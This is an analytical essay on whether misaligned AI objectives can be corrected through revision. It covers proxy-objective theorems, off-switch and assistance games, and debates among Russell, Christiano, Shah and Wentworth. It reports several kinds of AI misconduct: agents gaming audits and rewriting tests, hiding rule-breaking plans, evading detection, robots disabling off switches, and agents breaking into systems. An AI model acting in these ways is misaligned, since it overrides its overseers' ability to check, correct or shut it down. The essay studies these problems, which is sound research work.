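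In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of a somewhat more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

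### Faults that become harder to see

Penalizing a visible sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign without changing the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues corrected ten faults at once, they therefore accepted an attempt only if it had not made the model less coherent, more likely to refuse harmless requests or quicker to recognize a test. An auditor would find nothing harmful in a model that produced gibberish or refused every request, and a model that recognized the audit could behave well during it and misbehave afterwards.

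The jailbreak experiment shows why such checks matter. On one benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too much closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods that passed the check. In the worst case, the model agreed to only 6% of harmless requests, while passing required at least 58%. Without the check, the agents' scores would have favoured a model that was safer mainly because it refused too many requests to be useful.

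Agents that correct other models can also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted a model it had not improved, to get another chance at a higher score. In the rest, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so it may have missed tricks that it would not recognize as cheating. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

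Automated research can also go wrong without deliberate cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people supervising them notice. Developers would then be confident that they had corrected a model when they had not. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults with established tests, so their success is weak evidence that automated research can correct faults that are hard to judge.

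*Shallow Beliefs* gives a small example of such false confidence. The researchers tried to stop cheating from spreading into broader misalignment by first training the model on synthetic documents meant to instil a belief that would prevent it. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had adopted the belief, but the misalignment still spread after it learned to cheat. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned before it learned to cheat, mainly on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring.

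The timing of a check can also mislead engineers. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which a model could earn rewards by rewriting the tests of its own work. Its early attempts to do this mostly failed, and it went back to trying to solve the problems. When that did not earn enough reward either, it returned to rewriting the tests, more effectively than before. An engineer who checked the model during the middle period could reasonably have concluded that it had stopped cheating.

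## Mathematical models of revising an incomplete objective

Experiments show whether correction worked on particular systems, but not what it depends on in general. Several researchers, most of them at Russell's university, have studied this question mathematically. They model a person and a machine with a few equations and prove what follows. The proofs are exact, but they apply to real systems only as far as their assumptions hold.

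### When an incomplete objective becomes ruinous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treat the Midas problem as one of shared resources. A person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that counts only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise its score as high as possible.

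Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers optimize revenue and engagement because well-being is hard to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It ends up below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the designers choose.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose that three attributes share 12 units of some resource, and that the person's true utility is

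U = ln a + ln b + ln c

The logarithms give each attribute diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 8. The proxy is ln a + ln b, which omits c. If the robot starts with 4 units of each, it can raise its score only by taking units from c, and it does best to divide them equally between a and b.

| Units taken from c | a, b, c | Proxy score | True utility |
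|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 3.01 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 3.9 | 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

The proxy score cannot exceed 3.58, but true utility falls without limit as c approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the robot raises its proxy score by 0.16 and lowers the person's true utility by 2.15.

The same proxy can help at first. From a starting point of (2, 2, 8), where utility is 3.47, taking units from c raises utility until the robot reaches (4, 4, 4). Utility then falls, but the person is worse off than at the start only once c drops below about 1.07. A team that judged this objective by its early results would have good reason to keep it.

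Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the decline is certain under two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach it lie within a bounded range. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.

Given both, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds whatever optimization method the robot uses.

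The theorem's result depends on its conditions. If true utility were a + b + c, it would be 12 however the robot divided the units, and omitting c would do no harm. If a law kept c at 1 or above, utility could not fall below 3.41. Such a law works like a guardrail metric, but whoever passes it has to know that c matters. The theorem therefore supports Russell's claim that optimizing an incomplete objective harder makes things worse, but how much worse depends on how bad the omitted things can get.

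It also assumes that the robot never stops optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the model with other work on limiting how hard a system optimizes. Limiting optimization is one way to avoid the problem, and changing the proxy is another.

### What the reviewer has to know and do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked at Russell's research centre but agree with his critics that, in practice, "objectives are the subject of constant iteration." They therefore add to their model a person who reviews the robot's work at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

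This achieves nothing by itself, because a badly behaved robot could destroy most of c for a tiny gain in a before the first review. A person who wants to rule out any loss must therefore switch it off immediately. To avoid this, the model requires the robot to be *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources that increase the proxy attributes.

The person should then put into the proxy whatever matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's "sensitivity", the utility that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by the amount of the attribute. At (2, 2, 8) it is 0.5 for a and b but only 0.125 for c, so a proxy that omits c is good. At (4, 4, 4) all three sensitivities are equal and the robot should stop. If it overshoots to (5, 5, 2),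 c is now the most sensitive, and a new proxy that counts only c will move units back to c.

They prove that a person who keeps replacing the proxy in this way can make utility rise at every step. The proof requires all of the following:

- At each review the person can see every attribute, including those the proxy omits.
- The person knows how much each attribute matters at that moment, and can write a proxy that agrees with true utility as long as the omitted attributes stay where they are.
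- The attributes in the proxy matter strictly more than those left out.
- The robot changes the world slowly enough, compared with the time between reviews, that the proxy is still reliable when the next review comes.
- The robot is efficient.
- The robot accepts every new proxy and every order to switch off, and does not interfere with the reviews.
- Utility and the limits on resources change smoothly, without sudden thresholds. Extra units of an attribute never become more valuable or cheaper as their number grows.
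- There is one person, whose preferences stay the same.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only improvement. To guarantee the best result, the robot must also be able to hold every omitted attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this difficult, since nobody has a list of what was omitted.

Anyone who answers the Midas argument by pointing to revision relies on something like this list. Bing's engineers lacked visibility at first, because the measures they watched improved when the search results got worse. Facebook's staff saw some of the harm, but the model doesn't cover what happened next. It assumes that the reviewer is also the person harmed by a bad proxy, whereas Facebook's managers were deciding on behalf of other people.

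### The interval between reviews

Suppose the robot takes one unit from c each month, starting from (4, 4, 4). A person who reviews it after one month finds a loss of 0.05. After three months the loss is 0.75, about 14 times as much. If a quarterly review is late and happens at 3.9 months, the loss is 2.89, nearly four times what it was at three months.

The damage possible between reviews depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the interval, which is Bengio's objection to LeCun in mathematical form. If a new version takes three units a month, monthly reviews allow as much damage as quarterly reviews did when the robot took one unit a month.

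The loss also depends on whether c can recover. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it always can, because the robot may move resources in either direction. After a three-month mistake, a robot that returns one unit a month undoes the damage in another three months. But if c is a species or a person's trust, the lost units may be impossible to restore. If c stays at 1, the best possible result is 3.41, a permanent loss of 0.75.

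Frequent reviews then protect less than they seem to. Suppose each monthly review catches a fault that has permanently removed one unit of c, the engineers fix it, and the next version has a different fault. Utility goes from 4.16 to 4.11, then to 3.91, then to 3.41. The person ends up as badly off as after a three-month delay, even though every correction worked.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) point out in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. They study a system that can ask for help before it does something irreparable. In their setting, they prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the best possible behaviour, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks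 towards zero. Caution therefore need not reduce reward much in the long run, provided that the system can get help at the moment of the decision rather than in a later review.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In the model of regular reviews, only the person learns, and the robot takes each new proxy literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes a robot that treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer intended.

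In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, without considering that it might meet lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

Their alternative uses Bayes' rule. The robot considers many rewards w that Alice might have meant, and gives each one a probability after seeing the reward w̃ that she wrote:

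P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing what Alice wrote. V is how well a robot following w̃ would score under w on the maps Alice used for testing. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for rewards under which almost any behaviour would score well, and β represents the designer's assumed competence. Alice's maps had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it give the same V, and what she wrote is therefore not evidence that lava is harmless.

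The same applies to the navigation company's first formula, which sent traffic past the school. If the engineers had tested it only in the summer holidays, formulas with and without a penalty for school streets would have produced equally good routes. A program that had the dates of its tests could infer that it had no information yet about term time.

The robot still needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty, and averaging over the possible rewards is not enough. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar surface saves 4 points, and there is a 10% chance that the designer would count the damage as 20 points. The average damage is only 2 points, so a robot that maximizes average reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest reward in the worst plausible case, so it goes around the surface.

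They tested this in a small simulated world where lava made up 5% of the final map. In simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those readings directly. It did worse when her reward relied on a program that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it also had to work out which weighting of the raw readings would lead to the same behaviour as a reward based on those labels.

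A drawback of the method is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as a lake of lava. It also cannot infer an intention that is missing from its list of possible rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method is unlikely to work unless that list includes something close to the true reward. They considered only rewards that add up weighted features, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

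He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used that idea to model the revision loop. An engineer writes a reward that works in some test situations, later meets one where it fails, and revises it. He and Dragan treat each revision as further evidence about one underlying reward. Their program looks for the test situation in which the engineer's next revision would provide the most information about that reward, and proposes it instead of waiting for the engineer to come across a failure.

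He and Dragan tried this method with simulated designers and with robotics experts. In a simplified driving task where a car had to merge into the left lane, it improved the car's behaviour in new situations faster than other ways of choosing tests. But it can only propose situations that its simulator can produce, and it assumes that a single reward is right for all of them. For the navigation company, it might have proposed a test on a street with a school, but only if the simulator included schoolchildren.

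In their earlier slides, *Assistive Robust Reward Design*, Dragan and He (2020) write that "AI systems treat reward functions as set in stone," and the next line is "We write reward functions iteratively." These two lines come close to settling the dispute over whether the standard model misdescribes how engineers work.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model goes further than revising a written reward. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R, and θ, which represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far, including what the person has done, so a request, a correction or a sigh can all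 count as evidence about θ.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to study the coffee robot, which scores higher by disabling the person who can switch it off. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the robot has only a probability distribution for U.

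A rational person lets the plan go ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting at once and switching off. Waiting is never worse than either, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

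Suppose a robot has found a cheap flight. Booking it is worth 10 if the person wants to go and −10 if not, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that they want to go. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person will stop a booking they don't want, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The off switch is therefore worth 4 to the robot, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone even if nobody adds a penalty for disabling it.

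The result depends on the person's decision carrying information and on how often the person is wrong. If the robot modelled a switch-off as a random event, waiting could never beat the better of its other two options. If the person errs with probability q regardless of the stakes, waiting for approval of the flight is worth 6 − 10q, which is more than 2 only if q is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the person wants to go gets 9 by booking and 9.5 − 10q by waiting, so it waits only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to err itself.

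Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose estimate of U has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its true value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad than when it is confident either way. It also has more reason to wait when the person's decisions closely follow the plan's true value.

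Deference therefore fails in several cases:

- The robot is certain about U and the person is less than perfectly rational. Acting on its own estimate then always scores at least as high as waiting.
- The person's judgement is poor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.
- The robot can get its information elsewhere. It might disable the switch, find out what the person wants by other means, and then decide for itself.

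The toddler's car shows that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. The danger is that a robot wrongly treats a competent adult like the toddler, and the inequality doesn't protect against this because the mistake is in the robot's model of the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers several other models of imperfect people, including people who cannot rank some of their options. In each model, a robot that is certain will disable its switch.

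A robot that is as uncertain as possible cannot choose anything useful to propose, so designers cannot solve this by maximizing its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty to make it more deferential reduces its value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling robots would therefore have a commercial reason to make them more confident than its safety engineers would like.

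### Learning first or learning while acting

A machine can learn what people want without playing an assistance game. The blog post *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a naive plan that some researchers discussed in the 2010s. They would infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize it. Such a machine would learn its objective but not revise it afterwards. Assistance games were partly a response to the problems with this plan.

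Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites one main advantage of assistance from their work. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can limit its learning to the uncertainties that affect its decisions.

Asking drivers about tolls cut the navigation program's average trip from the equivalent of 28 minutes to 25. A program that asked everyone at sign-up and then froze the answers would save the same 3 minutes, so freezing the answers does no harm if the designers ask the right questions in advance. Suppose a ferry then opens that takes 20 minutes, compared with 30 by road, and half of all drivers dislike boats as much as 16 extra minutes of driving. The frozen program has no answers about ferries, so it treats everyone as average, which adds a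 mean of 3 minutes a trip until the company writes a new questionnaire. A program that was still learning would ask the first time a ferry came up, and would never ask drivers who live nowhere near the water.

Assistance games still have a fixed objective. Shah and colleagues also showed that if the way the person behaves is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving an ordinary decision problem with one hidden fact, θ. The machine maximizes a fixed formula in which θ is unknown. Its designers also have to supply a list of possible values for θ and a model of how people behave when they want each one. If either is wrong, the machine will draw wrong conclusions from the evidence, and engineers will again have to correct the error.

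Such errors can be serious. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying restaurants in a new city. An assistant that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slight errors in an inferred reward can make an assistant harmful. It instead proposes machines that increase a person's power to affect what happens, without guessing what the person wants, though this power is also a proxy.

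### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve only very simple versions of these games. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. A machine that plans under uncertainty about a reward has to account for what it might learn from every action, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). In this version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The score rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and falls by 1 for each mistake.

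A standard reinforcement-learning method taught the assistant to do almost nothing, because it was unsure of the plan and its early attempts to build were mostly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then adjusted the reward, as the practitioners in earlier surveys did. They tried counting only the assistant's own blocks, although they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. Even with these changes, the assistant built at most about 7% of the house.

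AssistanceZero works better because it separates guessing the house plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which blocks belong where and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% of the house.

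Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks.

This is good evidence that learning while acting can work when there are many possible goals, but a house in Minecraft is a simple goal. The plan is complete before the game begins, every block is right or wrong, and anyone can remove a misplaced one. The result also depended on how the assistant modeled the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, and those that assumed people act almost optimally predicted players' actions poorly. They did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF,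 which they say would be hard to apply to the game.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In their model, the person knows a fact about the world that is hidden from the assistant, and the assistant observes only the person's actions. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

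### Whether a revision loop is a slow assistance game

Defenders of engineering practice could point out that the navigation company and its program together already do much of what an assistance game requires. The difference is in what happens before each review. In the earlier example of the robot that could take 3 units from c, suppose there is an 80% chance that c does not matter to anybody. Taking the units gains 0.64 if c doesn't matter and loses 0.75 if it does, which averages 0.36. A robot in a revision loop takes them, and the engineers discover the result at the next review. In an assistance game, the robot asks first, because asking is worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. If c can recover and the review comes soon, the two approaches have nearly the same value. If c cannot recover, asking afterwards is worth less than asking before, by 0.15 here and by far more if the robot could take 3.9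 units.

A revision loop also continues only if someone outside the machine wants it to. The program gains nothing from the engineers' next revision and contributes nothing to it, except in designs like He and Dragan's. The two players in an assistance game share a reward by definition, but a company may revise its program to serve its own interests. A revision loop is therefore close to a slow assistance game when the reviewers want what the affected people want, the reviews come quickly compared with the harm, and the harm is reversible. The company's traffic formula is fairly close to such a game, but Facebook's feed was not.

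By Russell's criterion, RLHF in its usual form still fits the standard model, although its objective is learned from people's judgements rather than written down. The reward model is learned first and then fixed, and training maximizes its score as if it were the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues list two consequences. A model can earn reward by fooling the raters, and since raters usually judge one answer at a time, it gains little from asking a question that would help three messages later. Collecting new ratings and training again, as in the four-round experiment, turns RLHF into a revision loop. The instructions that users give a finished chatbot are only a partial exception to the standard model.

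Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers could train language models in assistance games instead. The parameter θ would be a description of a task, one language model would simulate a user who wants the task done, and the model in training would have to infer the task from the conversation. Because the reward would come at the end, asking a good question early would increase it. Another language model, which could see the description, would judge whether the task was complete. Misleading the simulated user would not increase the reward, but misleading the judge would, so engineers would still have to find and correct the judge's faults.

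## Whether correction still works on more capable systems

In Minecraft, players could see AssistanceZero's mistakes and undo them. Engineers who rely on the revision loop need to be able to do the same with far more capable systems. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that the most serious dangers come from systems whose mistakes people can't see or can't undo.

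Wentworth writes that in most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it doesn't show that those cases are likely. He also writes as if the process either works or fails, but feedback is often late or partial and still useful.

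Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton are more confident that correction will still work. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system that took commands too literally would fail in low-stakes use, long before anyone trusted it with higher-stakes work. Rohin Shah expects AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to correct faults as they appear.

These writers make different assumptions about whether small failures resemble large ones, whether people can judge a system's work, whether the system accepts changes, and whether developers have the time and a reason to stop.

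### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the coffee robot example. A robot that disables anyone who might interrupt its errand would do so in its first week in an office, and nobody would then put it in charge of a power station. Their argument is stronger than Pinker's remark that engineers test AI before using it, because customers also test a system when they try it on something minor before relying on it.

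But the argument holds only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. Suppose a company lets an agent make 10,000 purchases of under £100 and finds no theft. If the agent is equally likely to steal on every purchase, the chance of theft on any one purchase is very probably below 3 in 10,000. But if it would steal only a sum large enough to justify the risk of getting caught, the company can't tell from its record what it would do with £1 million.

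In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect the second kind of agent. He argues that a system that seeks influence will at first gain most by being useful and looking harmless, but that its incentives change once people depend on such systems too heavily to recover from a widespread failure. Some models have already behaved differently when they appeared to recognize a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help developers detect it.

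In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah said that if AI ever caused extinction by working against people, it would almost certainly have deceived them, since otherwise they would turn it off. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people earlier, when less was at stake. The incidents of 2026 support him so far, because developers found agents cheating and trying to avoid detection while the damage was still small. He was less sure that people would always recognize deliberate deception, and he had no particular argument that they couldn't mistake it for an ordinary malfunction.

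Christiano also worries that developers who are good at correcting small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and that without a clear warning they may be unwilling to pay for an expensive solution. This is a reason to look for the causes of small failures as well as fix them. Blocking one route out of a test environment removes a warning, but finding out why agents look for such routes may prevent the larger failure.

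Some harms do not appear at a small scale. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have revealed the harm, because it appeared only after decades of widespread use. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, so correction did work, but the ban could not undo what lead had done to children's brains.

He also imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, and its owner shares the plans online. Only later does somebody realize that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, and by then the plans have spread across the internet and can't be recalled. The owner would have learned of the danger by asking the model. A developer could add that question to its standard tests, as AI companies already do for cyberattacks and biological weapons,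 but only after somebody had thought of the danger.

### Whether people can judge the work

Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon find it easiest to stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth argues that a model trained on human ratings similarly learns to avoid the mistakes that raters notice, while the ones they overlook remain.

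Suppose a model makes 100 harmful mistakes a day, and raters can recognize 80 of them. Training eliminates nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the others, which leaves 8 recognizable mistakes and 20 hidden ones. Users are much better off with 28 mistakes a day, but the share that raters can recognize has fallen from 80% to 29%. If raters judge the model by the mistakes they find, they will think harmful mistakes have fallen by 90%, when they have fallen by 72%.

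Wentworth accepts that RLHF fixes some problems, but he calls it "uniquely terrible" because he knows of no other method that makes the remaining problems harder to see. That is too harsh, since any method that trains against a visible sign of misbehaviour can have the same effect. The audits by Chen and colleagues also count against the idea that correction mostly hides faults.

Companies and governments have always given people reasons to hide problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that nobody in the twentieth century could easily have wiped humanity out. This is a fair answer, but it makes his argument depend on how powerful AI becomes as well as on how well it hides its faults.

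People who can't judge a system's work might ask another AI for help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by running water through a pile of dung and mixing the product with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, however long they debate. He could follow the recipe himself to find out, but then he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he doesn't trust.

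The lord's position is a little better than Wentworth suggests. He could make a pinch of the powder, light it from a distance, and learn from the flash which adviser to believe. This would work because a small amount of gunpowder is a fair guide to what a large amount will do. If small trials are misleading as well, he has no safe way to check.

Christiano thinks trial and error itself favours goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and see which ones work. Christiano says this method can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because that requires understanding what would make the choice a good one. Christiano overstates the contrast slightly, since Bob will learn something from watching Alice in office. But that takes years, and Bob will never see how her opponent would have governed.

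As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, Christiano expects the gap between what people measure and what they want to widen. A police force told to reduce complaints may suppress them. At first, people will notice such problems, improve the measure and add restrictions. Eventually, he predicts, the systems will become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so repairs will also need trial and error, guided by another easily measured number.

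Facebook is a small example of what Christiano describes, because its managers judged corrections to MSI by their effect on MSI. It shows that this can happen, but not that it will spread through a whole society. His prediction is also hard to check as events unfold because, by his account, people really would be getting richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

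Shah expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, which would help people find faults that raters miss. An image classifier with one narrow task can rely on features that no human would use, and he mentioned a network that seemed to have a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system trained on a very wide range of tasks would need more general concepts, such as objects, causes and deception, so researchers might be able to find the part of a network that responds when one person is deceiving another. He said this was an intuition that he had not yet worked out an argument for. He also thought it "totally possible", much as Christiano predicted, that AI systems could gradually take over the running of the economy, without deceiving anyone, until people had little say in it.

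### Whether the system accepts changes

The theorem about repeatedly replacing a proxy assumes that the robot accepts every replacement. In a passage of his book that Hanson quotes in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Russell predicts that capable machines built on the standard model "will resist attempts to switch them off".

Shah doubted that trained systems would be so single-minded. Russell's prediction is easiest to defend for a machine whose objective is separate from its general intelligence, so that the intelligence will serve whatever objective somebody inserts. Shah thought training instead produces a jumble of habits that tend to earn reward. Such a system might be easier to correct. He compared it to humans, who seek power and safety but not relentlessly, and who often change their goals when somebody persuades them to.

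Shah recognized that the comparison is not entirely reassuring. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people came to pursue other things. If a developer had been using evolution to make creatures that reproduce as much as possible, the project would have failed just when the creatures became intelligent. Shah said that his point mostly made him less confident in the arguments for danger and was not an argument for safety.

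Christiano describes how resistance to correction could arise even if nobody gave the system a bad objective. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing what its trainers want is a good way to gain influence. He did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them often is that many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while relatively few match what its designers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

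If such systems did appear, ordinary correction could make them harder to find. Developers who give more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative also reward systems that are good at seeming cooperative. According to Christiano, a test can catch such a system only while the people or programs running the test have information the system lacks.

In the 2026 cases described earlier, developers could still pause, retrain or withdraw a system once they had found the fault. That is some evidence against Russell's prediction, at least for systems of this ability. But agents tried to avoid detection, and a system that hides a fault from its developers can avoid correction without having to resist it.

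### Repairing a system or designing a safe one

Russell thinks it is a mistake for researchers to start by asking how to correct a finished system. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to other safety researchers, he compared their job to making an alien spaceship safe for humanity after it has landed, and said, "Good luck with that." He wants AI whose design rules out dangerous behaviour, so that nobody has to find it and train it away.

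Russell also changed his account of what is wrong with current systems. Two years after writing that the standard model covered almost all of them, he said that large language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective". Their developers train them to imitate people, and people have goals, so the models probably acquire goals too. His example was a chatbot that tried to persuade users to marry it, a normal human goal that is bizarre in a machine. He was describing only the first stage of training, since developers also use rewards. But if he is right about that stage, some of a model's goals come from its training text rather than from a reward function or penalty term that engineers could correct.

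Russell develops the contrast between repair and design in *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?*, an essay that a blogger reprints with hostile comments in *Red Lines* (2025). He argues that RLHF can make unacceptable answers rarer but can't justify a confident claim that they won't occur. "Safe" is too vague a word for a regulation, so he proposes a list of red lines, or obviously unacceptable kinds of behaviour. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross them.

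His model is nuclear power, where operators must prove that the expected time before damage to the reactor core exceeds a required minimum. The regulator can then question the proof's assumptions, for instance that two tubes made by the same company fail independently.

If each tube has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in a million years. But if a tenth of failures come from a manufacturing fault that breaks both tubes, both will fail about once in 10,000 years, or 100 times as often. A regulator can find the mistaken assumption of independence by reading the proof before any tube has failed, while someone who relied on correcting faults as they appeared might not find it until the accident.

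The blogger replies that the Wright brothers first had to discover how to fly, and that aircraft became safe only after many pilots had died. Similarly, the blogger says, nobody can make a fusion reactor safe until somebody knows how to make one work. This is essentially Hanson's objection to Russell's book, and it applies to any design that doesn't exist yet. Russell said in the talk that he was not ready to tell people to replace ChatGPT with an assistance-game machine.

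He did not accept that this excuses the companies. In a story he told, the aviation industry breeds ever-larger birds to carry passengers. When the regulator objects that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, the breeders have the regulations abolished. He meant that if companies can't make confident claims about the safety of their systems, it is because they chose a technology that doesn't allow such claims.

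Russell went too far when he said that a machine built in the right way would need no testing. Aviation and nuclear power, the industries he admires, analyse their designs in advance, but they also test them and investigate accidents. His own proposal includes a detector for systems that cross a red line, and an off switch as a backup. So his scheme still allows for repair, and he disagrees with the engineers mainly about how much they should have to prove before they rely on repair.

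One of the red lines that he listed in 2024 was breaking into other computer systems. OpenAI's agents crossed it two years later.

### Whether developers have time and reason to stop

Shah predicted that AI progress would be gradual, meaning that no system would be so far ahead of the previous one that people could learn nothing useful from their earlier mistakes. Such progress could still be fast in calendar time. He put the chance of disaster at perhaps 70% or more if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week, though he said he hardly knew how to think about such a world.

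Bergal suggested that competition might push companies to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah mostly disagreed, because a company that causes human extinction also destroys itself, whereas a country that threatens nuclear war hopes to hurt its enemy. He also saw no point at which one competitor would win everything. His argument is a good reason to expect that companies won't knowingly accept a large risk of extinction, but it is less convincing if they underestimate the risk or if other people suffer the harm, as many did from Facebook's feed.

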